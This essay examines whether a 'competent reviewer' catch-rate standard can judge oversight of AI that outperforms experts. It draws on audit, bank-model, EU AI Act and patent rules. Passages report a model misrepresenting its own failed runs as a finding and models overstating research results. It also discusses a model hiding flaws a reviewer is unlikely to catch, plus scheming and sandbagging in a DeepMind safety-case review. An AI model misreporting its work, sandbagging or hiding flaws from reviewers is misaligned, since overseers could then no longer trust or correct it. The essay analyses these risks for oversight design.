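# Judging AI oversight by what a competent reviewer would have caught, when AI exceeds experts

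## What a reviewer standard says and why stronger models strain it

Under a reviewer standard, a person who misses a failure is at fault if a competent reviewer would have caught it. Auditors, safety regulators and courts use such rules to judge people whose job is to check the work of others, and similar rules are now beginning to apply to people who check the work of AI systems. These rules rest on the usually unstated assumption that a competent person who examines work properly can tell whether it is sound. That assumption may be false for tasks at which AI systems now outperform the best human experts.

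In an invented case, an AI coding agent, a model that edits and runs software on its own, rewrites the part of a payment company's system that retries failed card payments. An engineer reads the 400-line change for forty minutes, sees that the automatic tests pass, and approves it. Eleven weeks later, the connection between two data centres drops for a little over thirty seconds, both centres retry the same payments, and 60,000 customers pay twice. The company opens an inquiry into whether the engineer should have caught the flaw, which was on the screen when the engineer approved the change.

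Flaws do lie dormant like this in ordinary software. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 with a bug that locked up servers only under a certain type of load. The bug ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage that November, and Microsoft said that AI agents had no part in it. The evidence for AI-written code is coarser. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four in five organisations may have had outages because of such code, but this figure counts organisations and doesn't show how often approved changes fail. AI can also contribute less directly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes system failures caused by patches for security flaws that AI had found.

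### The competent reviewer and the catch rate

The inquiry must first define the competent reviewer by five attributes: knowledge, ability, tools, time and date. Knowledge includes whether the reviewer knows that a retried payment needs a unique label so that the bank can reject the duplicate. Ability is separate, since two engineers with the same training can differ a good deal in how far ahead they trace a sequence of events. Tools matter because a reviewer with a simulator that cuts network connections at random might find the flaw in an afternoon, while one with only a text editor might never find it. Time matters because a reviewer can check more in two days than in forty minutes. The date determines what anyone could have known and which tools existed, so that an inquiry in December does not fault an engineer in March for overlooking a pattern of failure that researchers first described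 in June.

Reviewers who match on all five will still differ from one another, and from one day to the next, so the sensible quantity is a share. Write c(f) for the catch rate of a fault f: the share of reviewers of the stated kind who flag f under the stated conditions. Write τ for the threshold, the catch rate at which a fault starts to count as one the reviewer should have caught. Then:

missing f is a failure of oversight if and only if c(f) ≥ τ.

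This notation is for explanation. Rule-makers write such standards with words like "reasonable" and "competent" and rarely name a number, but those words have to settle the same choices that the symbols make explicit.

Suppose that 30 of 100 competent engineers would flag the double-payment flaw in forty minutes with an editor and the existing tests. Then c(f) = 0.3, and with a threshold of 0.5 the engineer who missed it committed no fault. If the hypothetical engineers had the simulator and two days, perhaps 80 of them would flag it. Then c(f) = 0.8 and the same engineer is at fault, although the code and the engineer's actions are the same. Much of any dispute over a reviewer standard will therefore be about those five attributes.

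The stated conditions must also limit false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every line has a catch rate of 1 and is useless. They must also specify whether "the reviewer" is one person or several. If three engineers each have an independent 0.3 probability of catching the flaw, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which puts the same flaw above the threshold. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If all three miss the flaw because their training never covered it, adding a fourth with the same training won't help.

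A catch rate also covers only part of effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, links the detection of errors to how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are, and how well the available interventions work. The catch rate reflects the first two factors but not the third. An engineer who flags the flaw but cannot stop the release has met the reviewer standard, even though the customers are still charged twice.

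### Designing oversight, assigning fault, permitting deployment

People use a reviewer standard for three jobs, and a low catch rate means something different in each.

When a company or a regulator designs an oversight system, nobody knows f yet, so the designer has to consider classes of fault and ask what knowledge, tools and time would lift the catch rate above the threshold for most of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, sets a requirement of this sort. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls it a capability standard and argues that regulators can hardly verify it, because they can see that a firm assigned and trained somebody but cannot easily tell whether that person could recognise and overturn a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that this capability declines when the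 system is good, presumably because a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets little practice at finding one.

After an accident, the fault is known, and the standard is used to decide whether a particular person or team did their job badly. Here, a low c(f) excuses them for missing the fault. The threshold τ sets how harsh the standard is, and any threshold below 1 is harsh on some reviewers. For example, if c(f) = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the standard blames a reviewer for a miss that four in ten competent colleagues would also have made.

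The same low number counts against a system when someone is deciding whether it may go into use. If the payment company learns that even good engineers catch only 5% of faults like the double payment, its engineer is blameless, but the company loses its reason to rely on the engineer's review. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a review can involve no failure of oversight and still be worthless.

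### How a model can exceed its reviewers

"Better than the experts" covers situations that affect c(f) very differently.

Experts can sometimes easily check work they could not have produced. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 × 97 does. The difference is far larger for a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can check line by line. People still have to confirm that it proves the statement they wanted, but that is much less work than finding the proof. In these cases, the reviewer standard works almost as well even when a model produces work that no human could.

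Experts can check some other work, such as the payment code, only with special tools or much more time than anyone has set aside. The standard still applies to this work, but the result depends on which tools and how many hours it allows for, and whoever decides that may have a stake in the outcome. A firm that uses an agent because it writes a change in four minutes is not likely to want a rule that requires two days for a proper review.

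Experts cannot check some work at all, even with all the tools and time they have. For example, a model might recommend one of two fifteen-year programmes of drug research based on thousands of small judgments about the chemistry literature. None of these judgments is decisive, and no expert can weigh them all again from scratch. Experts can confirm that the cited papers exist, but they can learn whether the recommendation was wrong only from the outcome, and perhaps not even then, since nobody will have run the other programme. The catch rate is close to zero, and the inquiry is also hard to conduct because someone must first establish that there was a fault.

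These distinctions apply to faults and only loosely to models, because a single report may contain both an arithmetic slip that any careful reader would find and a misjudgment that nobody could find.

### Uneven superiority

How far current models exceed experts depends heavily on the task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But when the research group Epoch AI tried that model and five others on tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied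 on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The failures are easier to see in an earlier run of the exercise, which used older models. The models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, with no human help and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading rubric and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do.

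A junior researcher who opened the logs would probably have seen the problem, so the catch rate for that fault is presumably high. Yet the same model had just set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, though it trailed the older Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Models show a similar gap when they do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper that the models had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains, and the article's subtitle includes the warning that AI "will claim otherwise".

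Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so the percentages don't measure the whole workforce. They do show that nobody can set the competent reviewer's level from a general statement that a model is or is not superhuman. The level has to fit the task, and sometimes the step within the task. It also goes out of date quickly. The top average in Epoch's results rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November, though the two runs may not be strictly comparable.

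AI's abilities are also uneven in investigations. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation when engineers look for the root cause of an outage. If investigators used such a model to examine the double payments, it would read the evidence quickly and thoroughly, but its answer about the cause would be doubtful.

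### Two ways the standard can collapse

Suppose that models keep improving while the competent reviewer remains a human without AI tools. Developers train and test against the faults that people notice, so those faults tend to go first. As an invented example, an older agent makes 100 faults in a thousand changes, 80 of them above the threshold, and a newer agent makes 20, with 2 above it. Total faults fall by 80%, but the faults that no reviewer answers for fall only from 20 to 18, and nine inquiries in ten now clear the overseer. In the limit, a competent reviewer could not be expected to catch any of the model's subtle mistakes, or any flaw it deliberately hid, since hiding a flaw well means choosing one with a low catch rate. Oversight then cannot fail by this standard, because a reviewer would be excused for missing every fault that remains.

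Some survey figures loosely fit this picture. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software. In it, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the time of review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. These answers could mean that faults are moving to places where reviewers do not see them, or simply that firms are shipping more code or reading less of it. There is some sign that they are reading less. The analytics company Faros AI, with data on 22,000 developers, found that changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. As paddo points out, neither data set links reviewed changes to their later failures, so the cause remains unclear.

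Raising the competent reviewer to the model's own level makes the standard too demanding instead of too lenient. Suppose that after the double payments, an investigator gives the 400 lines to a current model, which finds the flaw within a minute. If that model sets the standard, c(f) is near 1 for this fault and almost any other, so the engineer is to blame for almost every harm that gets through, however careful they were. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it may have its merits, but it doesn't depend on how well the engineer did the review.

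A reviewer as strong as the model may still miss some faults. A second copy of a model can share the first's blind spots, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would lead a machine reviewer to approve some of the faults it would have made itself. An inquiry could easily overlook this, because it gives the model code that everyone already knows is faulty.

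### Patent law and hindsight

Patent law has long judged inventions against an imaginary person who is less skilled than many inventors. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to the "skilled person", a hypothetical practitioner of ordinary skill who knows the prior art, meaning everything publicly known in the field before the date that matters for the patent. (American lawyers often write PHOSITA, for "person having ordinary skill in the art".) The actual inventor's ability doesn't affect the test. Patent offices and courts therefore have to decide what the skilled person knows, how able that person is and what tools they use, and they are now arguing over whether those tools include AI. The parallel with reviewing AI is imperfect. The patent test is whether the skilled person could have arrived at an invention, while an inquiry must decide whether a reviewer would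 have noticed a flaw, which can be much easier or much harder. Raising the level of skill also denies patents to inventors, whereas assuming a more capable reviewer puts more blame on real reviewers.

Patent examiners and accident investigators know how things turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. Psychologists have demonstrated this bias in many experiments. Investigators usually have no measurement of c(f), so they estimate it after seeing f, and their estimate tends to be too high. If the true rate is 0.3 and knowledge of the accident pushes the estimate to 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 will wrongly classify the miss as a fault. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision as worse because its result was bad, affects how investigators judge the review itself. A forty-minute review that would have seemed ordinary had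 the connection held looks careless once 60,000 people have paid twice. Stronger models could well make hindsight bias worse, because investigators who have just read a model's clear one-paragraph explanation of the flaw will find it hard to believe that an engineer could look at the same lines and see nothing wrong.

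## The competent reviewer in current audit and AI rules

Rules for financial audits, bank models and high-risk AI systems all describe a reviewer who checks someone else's work. They describe the reviewer's knowledge fairly well but mostly leave out the time and tools available. Some also use a test other than whether the reviewer would have caught a fault.

### The experienced auditor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1215*, in the amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires an audit file to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the audit team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. A note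 defines an experienced auditor as someone who reasonably understands audit activities and has studied the company's industry and its accounting problems.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) describes nearly the same reviewer in its version of the international standard ISA 230. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) also requires the reviewer to have practical audit experience and to understand the relevant law and the company's business environment.

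Under both standards, an audit team complies if an experienced auditor reading the file could follow its work, whether or not that auditor would have found a misstatement the team missed. Under a similar rule for the double payments, an outside engineer would read the record of the review. That record presumably holds an approval and a list of passed tests, so the outsider could not tell whether the reviewing engineer had considered what happens when two data centres retry the same payment. The record would fail however many competent reviewers would have caught the flaw, whereas a record with a clear but mistaken argument that duplicates were impossible would pass.

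The standards set strict rules for when and how auditors document their work. Under both the American and British standards, a spoken explanation is not sufficient support on its own. American firms have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the audit file, and British firms have 60. American auditors who add anything later must record the date, their name and the reason. American auditors must also keep any information that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters. These requirements make it harder for a team to construct better reasoning after a failure comes to light. However, the FRC accepts that auditors cannot practicably record every judgment they make.

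### Due care and the informed third party

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to exercise due professional care in their checking. This means working with reasonable care and diligence, acting with integrity, complying with the rules, and exercising professional scepticism. A sceptical auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and accepts only persuasive evidence.

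Auditors aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB describes this as a high level of assurance, short of certainty, which auditors reach by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated, so limiting it serves partly as a threshold, but the standard sets no numerical limit. It also provides that competence "is measured both qualitatively and quantitatively", but gives no measure.

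Two features of the audit rules would be useful in reviewing AI. The first is materiality, which means that auditors answer only for misstatements large enough to matter, individually or together, so nobody has to argue about who should have caught trivial faults. The second is that an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. A reviewer asked to approve a model's choice between two fifteen-year drug programmes would also lack enough evidence, and under an audit rule should withhold approval. The engineer at the payment company had no equivalent of a disclaimer, unless refusing to approve the change counts as one.

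Accountants also have an ethics code, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), that includes a "reasonable and informed third party" test. When deciding, for example, whether a financial interest threatens their objectivity, accountants consider whether such a person would probably reach the same conclusions. The third party need not be an accountant, but has enough knowledge and experience to evaluate the conclusions impartially. They weigh the facts that the accountant knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, "at the time the conclusions are made".

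That last condition excludes anything learned later, so the test is unusually clear about the date at which knowledge is judged. The test is weaker in another respect, because the accountant whose conduct is in question must imagine the third party. Someone who has overlooked a problem will tend to imagine a third party who overlooks it too. The code warns accountants about several biases, including automation bias, the tendency to favour the output of automated systems even when other information casts doubt on it.

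### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical and economic models to set loan terms, value assets and estimate losses. For fifteen years, American regulators relied on *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Challengers needed incentives, competence and influence. They were more likely to push back if they worked separately from the developers and if their pay did not discourage it. They also needed enough authority for someone to act on what they found, which a catch rate does not measure.

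The 2011 text also notes that people who use a model in their own business can make poor challengers, because they tend to question it when its results hurt them and leave it alone when the results help. The payment company might see the same pattern, since engineers who benefit from an agent's speed have a reason to examine its failures but not its successes.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps the principle of effective challenge. The people who perform it should be objective experts with appropriate expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about changes.

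The regulators also accept that an expert may not be able to judge a model by studying how it was built. They suggest that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which help people see what drives a model's output, or to compare the model with others. Validators should also compare a model's outputs with what happened. A validator with several years of loan records can show that a model underestimates defaults without knowing how to build a better one. Checking against outcomes works well when they are frequent and easy to read. It would have been little use in the eleven weeks before the double payments, when every retry appeared to succeed.

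The guidance has limited force over AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls. In a separate framework, the OCC (2026) explains to bank examiners how to evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence" in credit decisions, payments and other routine business. The framework has sections on human-in-the-loop controls and independent challenge.

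### The AI Act and the ability to override

As Bauer explains, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

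Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation that came into force in July moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. The obligations for Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, now begin on 2 August 2028.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two positions an overseer can occupy to a gate and a switch. A gate is a person whose contribution the system needs to produce a decision, such as the payment engineer whose approval the change needed. A switch is a person who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two can look alike on an organisation chart, and neither position guarantees competence. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight in the legal sense also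 requires the person to be properly prepared and able to intervene effectively. The European Commission took a similar view in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Bauer reports that, under these guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output.

Nobody can observe this ability while the system is working properly, because a skilled overseer and an inattentive one both let sound output through and leave identical records. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the particular output. It is valuable because the overseer would have stopped the output if it had been defective. To verify compliance, a regulator has to find out what would have happened in cases that mostly did not occur.

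Evidence of how well an overseer catches errors arrives slowly. Suppose an overseer sees 500 decisions a month and one in a thousand is wrong. On average, ten errors would take twenty months to appear. An overseer who stops 90% of errors would stop about nine of the ten, and one who stops half would stop about five. But by luck, the weaker overseer would stop eight or more about one time in eighteen. After twenty months, the supplier has probably replaced the model, so the results describe oversight of a system no longer in use.

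The calculation also assumes that somebody else finds the errors the overseer missed. If nobody does, the record contains only successes. Counting overrides doesn't solve this, because an overseer who rejects a lot of sound output will also have a high count. A regulator could gather evidence faster by planting known errors, but ordinary compliance records don't contain planted errors.

To show why training records are weak evidence, Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study is small and covers a single diagnosis, but its participants had the sort of training an organisation would cite to show that its overseers were competent. Gaube and colleagues list "who is qualified" to oversee AI among the open questions. They also warn that badly designed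 oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

### Outside reviewers of frontier AI

Review of the most capable models has so far depended largely on what developers choose to publish or share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) stands out because it records who the reviewers were, how they worked and how long the review took. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one was Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

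DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It cited tests indicating that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If DeepMind is wrong about what a model needs to cause severe harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro may be dangerous even if every test result is correct.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their expertise covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each read the paper alone and noted concerns. The team then mapped ways the model could cause harm, searched the argument for gaps, weighed the evidence, and built three counter-arguments. The reviewers advise others to form their own view of the risks before reading the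 developer's, so that the developer's framing does not narrow what they look for.

DeepMind had listed some weaknesses in its argument. The reviewers added others, and the most damaging concerned the need for stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, nobody hid anything, and the faulty change passed through a privileged channel after ordinary controls had failed.

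Only one of these examples meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the financial threshold at $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than that, but CrowdStrike's mistake caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind could also answer that its premise concerned sabotage, while these were mistakes. That is not very reassuring, since a saboteur could submit a change that looks exactly like a mistake. The accidents therefore support the narrower point that severe harm can occur without top-level stealth.

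The team also found that DeepMind had not specified which system the case covered, such as whether it included the tools and memory that employees might connect to the model. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the same claim about real use. DeepMind had also offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests.

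DeepMind may have addressed some of these gaps in unpublished work. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, had little contact with the company, and could not tell whether it had further risk analyses. Their work also does not provide a catch rate, because there was only one team and nobody knows how many faults the case contained. It shows that people who could not have built Gemini 2.5 Pro can find serious problems in an argument about it, but human researchers wrote that argument, so the reviewers were checking the work of their peers.

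Barrett and colleagues consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest work to their own. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the company's August 2026 report in November. A reviewer's access to internal evidence may matter as much as skill in such reviews, and a reviewer standard would have to specify that access as part of the reviewer's knowledge or tools.

In software, a more everyday version of the competent reviewer is the project maintainer. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the company Cognition released in October 2026, is based on whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. A maintainer knows the project's conventions and history, which an outside expert may not. But maintainers also merge changes whose flaws they fail to notice. The payment engineer approved the faulty change, so a test that reproduced that engineer's judgment would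 count the change as a success.

### What the rules leave blank

The table applies the attributes from the payment example to each text. "Blank" means that the rule sets no requirement for the reviewer.

| Rule or practice | Knowledge | Ability | Tools | Time | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced auditor, US | Audit activities, the industry and its accounting issues | Blank beyond "experienced" | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
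| Experienced auditor, UK | Audit processes, standards, law, business and industry | Practical audit experience | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Due professional care, US | Accounting and auditing standards, securities rules, the industry | Enough for the assigned work | Blank | Blank | Blank | "High level of assurance", no number |
| Reasonable and informed third party | Facts the accountant knew or should have known, plus relevant experience | Able to evaluate the conclusions impartially | Blank | Blank | When the accountant reached the conclusions | Would "likely" reach the same conclusions |
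| Effective challenge, 2026 | Technical and modelling knowledge | "Appropriate expertise" | Examples only | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limits | Able to interpret, override and stop | Left to the system's design | Blank | Blank | "Effective" oversight, no number |
| DeepMind safety case review | Safety engineering, governance, machine learning, evaluations | Strong technical background | A structured method for testing arguments | About four person-months, used but not required | Blank | No credible doubt that could change the conclusion |

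Every row has an entry for knowledge, but no rule sets a minimum time. Whether the payment engineer was at fault depended on time and tools, and an inquiry applying any of these rules would have to choose those conditions itself after the accident. Professions may have managed despite these gaps because their members broadly agreed on how long a job takes and what equipment it needs. People who review AI agents' work have had little time to form such customs.

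### How able the reviewer has to be

None of these rules requires a reviewer who could have produced the work, but most assume one who can tell whether it is right at least as well as its author can. This assumption is clearest in the AI Act, because an overseer who cannot recognise a wrong output has no sound basis for overriding it. Due professional care, the informed third party and the maintainer's decision to merge depend on the same assumption. Of these, only the audit rules cover cases where the assumption fails, by requiring the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

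Effective challenge depends less on what a competent reviewer would have caught, since validators can compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers watch a system's performance over days or weeks while other people check individual outputs. Developers could discover that a system goes wrong too often even if no overseer could have spotted each error. They would still need to learn the right answers eventually, and by then some of the harm may be done.

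The documentation standards put the burden on the author instead. If an experienced outsider cannot follow the file, the audit team has failed, even if its work was excellent. Under the same rule, an AI agent would have to leave a record that an ordinary engineer could follow, and its developer could not excuse a gap by saying the agent was more capable than the reader. This rule is weak because a capable agent can write an explanation that is clear, complete and wrong, and a reader who understands every line may still approve the change.

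## How patent law defines and proves its skilled person

Since *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), patent courts have argued about what an imaginary professional would have known and done. In that case, the US Supreme Court refused to protect a new and useful porcelain doorknob because "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" could have developed it from existing knowledge. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) describes this as the first clear statement in American law that an invention must also be a real step beyond what the trade already knows.

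Judges soon used the mechanic for other purposes. In 1910, in a case over the Wright brothers' aeroplane patent, Judge Learned Hand relied on a "skilled mechanic" to decide both whether the patent explained the invention adequately and whether a rival's machine was equivalent to it. But judges could not settle how far beyond the mechanic an inventor had to go. They called this extra quality "invention", and in 1950 Hand complained that it was "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law.

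Congress tried to fix this in 1952 with section 103 of the Patent Act. Its current wording bars a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, given the prior art, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the date of the patent application. Mandel (2008) recounts in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the Senate committee hoped the new wording would have "some stabilizing effect" and that somebody would later work out detailed criteria, which for the most part nobody has done.

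### How courts find the level of skill

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out four factual inquiries for deciding whether an invention was obvious. A court must establish what the prior art contains, how the claimed invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. It must also consider any objective evidence, such as other people's failure to solve the same problem. The judge then decides obviousness as a question of law.

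In Graham, the Supreme Court skipped its own third inquiry and never said how skilled the person of ordinary skill was. Graham's patent covered a spring mechanism that let the shank of a plough rise when it struck a rock. The justices compared it closely with earlier ploughs and then declared that a person of ordinary skill "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". Mandel asks whether that person was a farmer who used a plough or an engineer in John Deere's research laboratory. The farmer might well have missed something that the engineer would have seen at once.

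In *In re GPAC* (1995), the Federal Circuit, which hears most American patent appeals, listed factors for determining the level of skill in a field. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises them as the type of problems that arise in the field, earlier solutions, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people working in the field. A court need not use every factor, and one may outweigh the rest. Courts usually end up describing the skilled person by a degree and a number of years' experience.

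*Person skilled in the art*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, gives a fuller definition. The skilled person is a practitioner with average knowledge and ability who knows what is common knowledge in the field at the relevant date. They have access to everything in the prior art and the "means and capacity for routine work and experimentation" that are normal in the field. They look for ideas in neighbouring fields, and in remote ones if the problem prompts them to. If the problem points to another field for its solution, the specialist in that field becomes the skilled person. Sometimes the skilled person is a research or production team.

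This definition covers several things that the audit and AI rules omit. It gives the person an ordinary laboratory, or the field's equivalent, and fixes the date. Under it, whether "the reviewer" is one person or several depends on how people in the field actually work. It does not set a number of hours. An inquiry into the double payments could borrow most of this definition and give the competent reviewer the equipment and support normal for reviewing payment code. That would help only once reviewers of AI agents' work had settled on a normal practice.

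### Reading everything and inventing nothing

No real person has the skilled person's combination of abilities. Courts presume that this person knows all the relevant prior art, however obscure. In 1966, an appeals court suggested picturing the inventor working in a shop with the prior art documents hanging on the walls. Some of those documents may even have been secret at the time, because an earlier patent application can count as prior art even if the patent office had not yet published it. Durie and Lemley (2008) note in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions* that no human being would ever meet this standard.

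Yet in *Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid* (1985), the Federal Circuit described this perfectly informed person as someone who follows "the line of conventional wisdom in the art" and does not set out to innovate, whether through long and expensive research or extraordinary insight. The Supreme Court relaxed this standard in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) by crediting the person with ordinary creativity, but the skilled person still isn't an inventor.

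Both departures from reality have a purpose. Charging everyone with knowledge of the prior art gives inventors a reason to search it before they start work, and avoids arguments about whether a typical chemist would have come across a particular Hungarian thesis. The skilled person's inventiveness is limited because society gains little by granting a monopoly on something that would have appeared anyway. A person who follows conventional wisdom is a rough guide to what the field would have produced without the prospect of a patent. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen give reasons like these, but add that courts have rarely spelled them out.

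AI may make the presumption of total knowledge harder to defend. The presumption used to rest on the assumption that at least one person, even if only the author, had read each document. The USPTO points out that AI can produce vast numbers of technical disclosures that no human has reviewed, and asks whether it still makes sense to presume that the skilled person knows them.

A reviewer standard could separate knowledge from ability in the same way. An inquiry might presume that the payment engineer knew every published account of duplicate charges but had only ordinary skill at tracing how such a failure could arise in new code. Companies would then have a reason to collect incident reports and show them to their reviewers. However, the presumption would be harsh on individual engineers, who could lose their jobs for overlooking an obscure incident report, whereas an inventor who overlooks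 an obscure document loses a patent. Few engineers control how much time their employer gives them to read.

### The donkey and the genius

Patent law also uses the skilled person to test enablement, the duty to describe an invention well enough for that person to make and use it. This leads to a common complaint that courts treat the skilled person as a donkey when judging obviousness and a genius when judging enablement. Suppose that an inventor patents a new catalyst but leaves out the temperature at which it works. The inventor's lawyer argues that the catalyst was not obvious because an ordinary chemist would never have thought of it, and that the patent is enabled because the same chemist could easily find the temperature. A competitor who wants to cancel the patent argues the opposite on both points.

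The two arguments can be consistent. Coming up with a catalyst is harder than following an incomplete recipe for one, so the same chemist could fail at the first task and succeed at the second. The complaint is valid only if a court assumes a different level of ability for each question. The European Patent Office rules this out by requiring the same level of skill for both.

American law is less clear. The enablement provision, section 112, refers to "any person skilled in the art" without the word "ordinary", and nobody is sure whether the omission matters. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen find that most judges treat the skilled person for enablement and the one for obviousness as the same, but that the case law contains some differences. For enablement, the skilled person may be a composite of experts from several disciplines and needs to know only the documents that were reasonably available.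 Some courts have also treated the person who judges obviousness as a designer and the person who reads the patent as a user. In a case about hinges for beehives, the judges measured obviousness by the knowledge of someone skilled in fasteners rather than that of a beekeeper.

Another difference has largely disappeared. Courts used to test obviousness at the date of invention and enablement at the later date of filing, so the reader of the patent had more recent knowledge. The USPTO's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) explains that, for patents under the law that took effect in March 2013, Congress moved the obviousness date to just before filing.

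Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen propose deliberately defining separate skilled persons for obviousness, enablement and infringement, each suited to the purpose of that part of the law. A researcher is well placed to judge whether an invention was within reach, and a competent reader to judge whether its description is usable. But separate levels would also give lawyers more room to argue for a low level of skill on one issue and a high level on another. With a single level, neither side can raise or lower it to help on one issue without weakening its position on another. For example, a patent owner who describes the field as very able makes it easier to show that the patent is enabled, but also easier to attack the patent as obvious.

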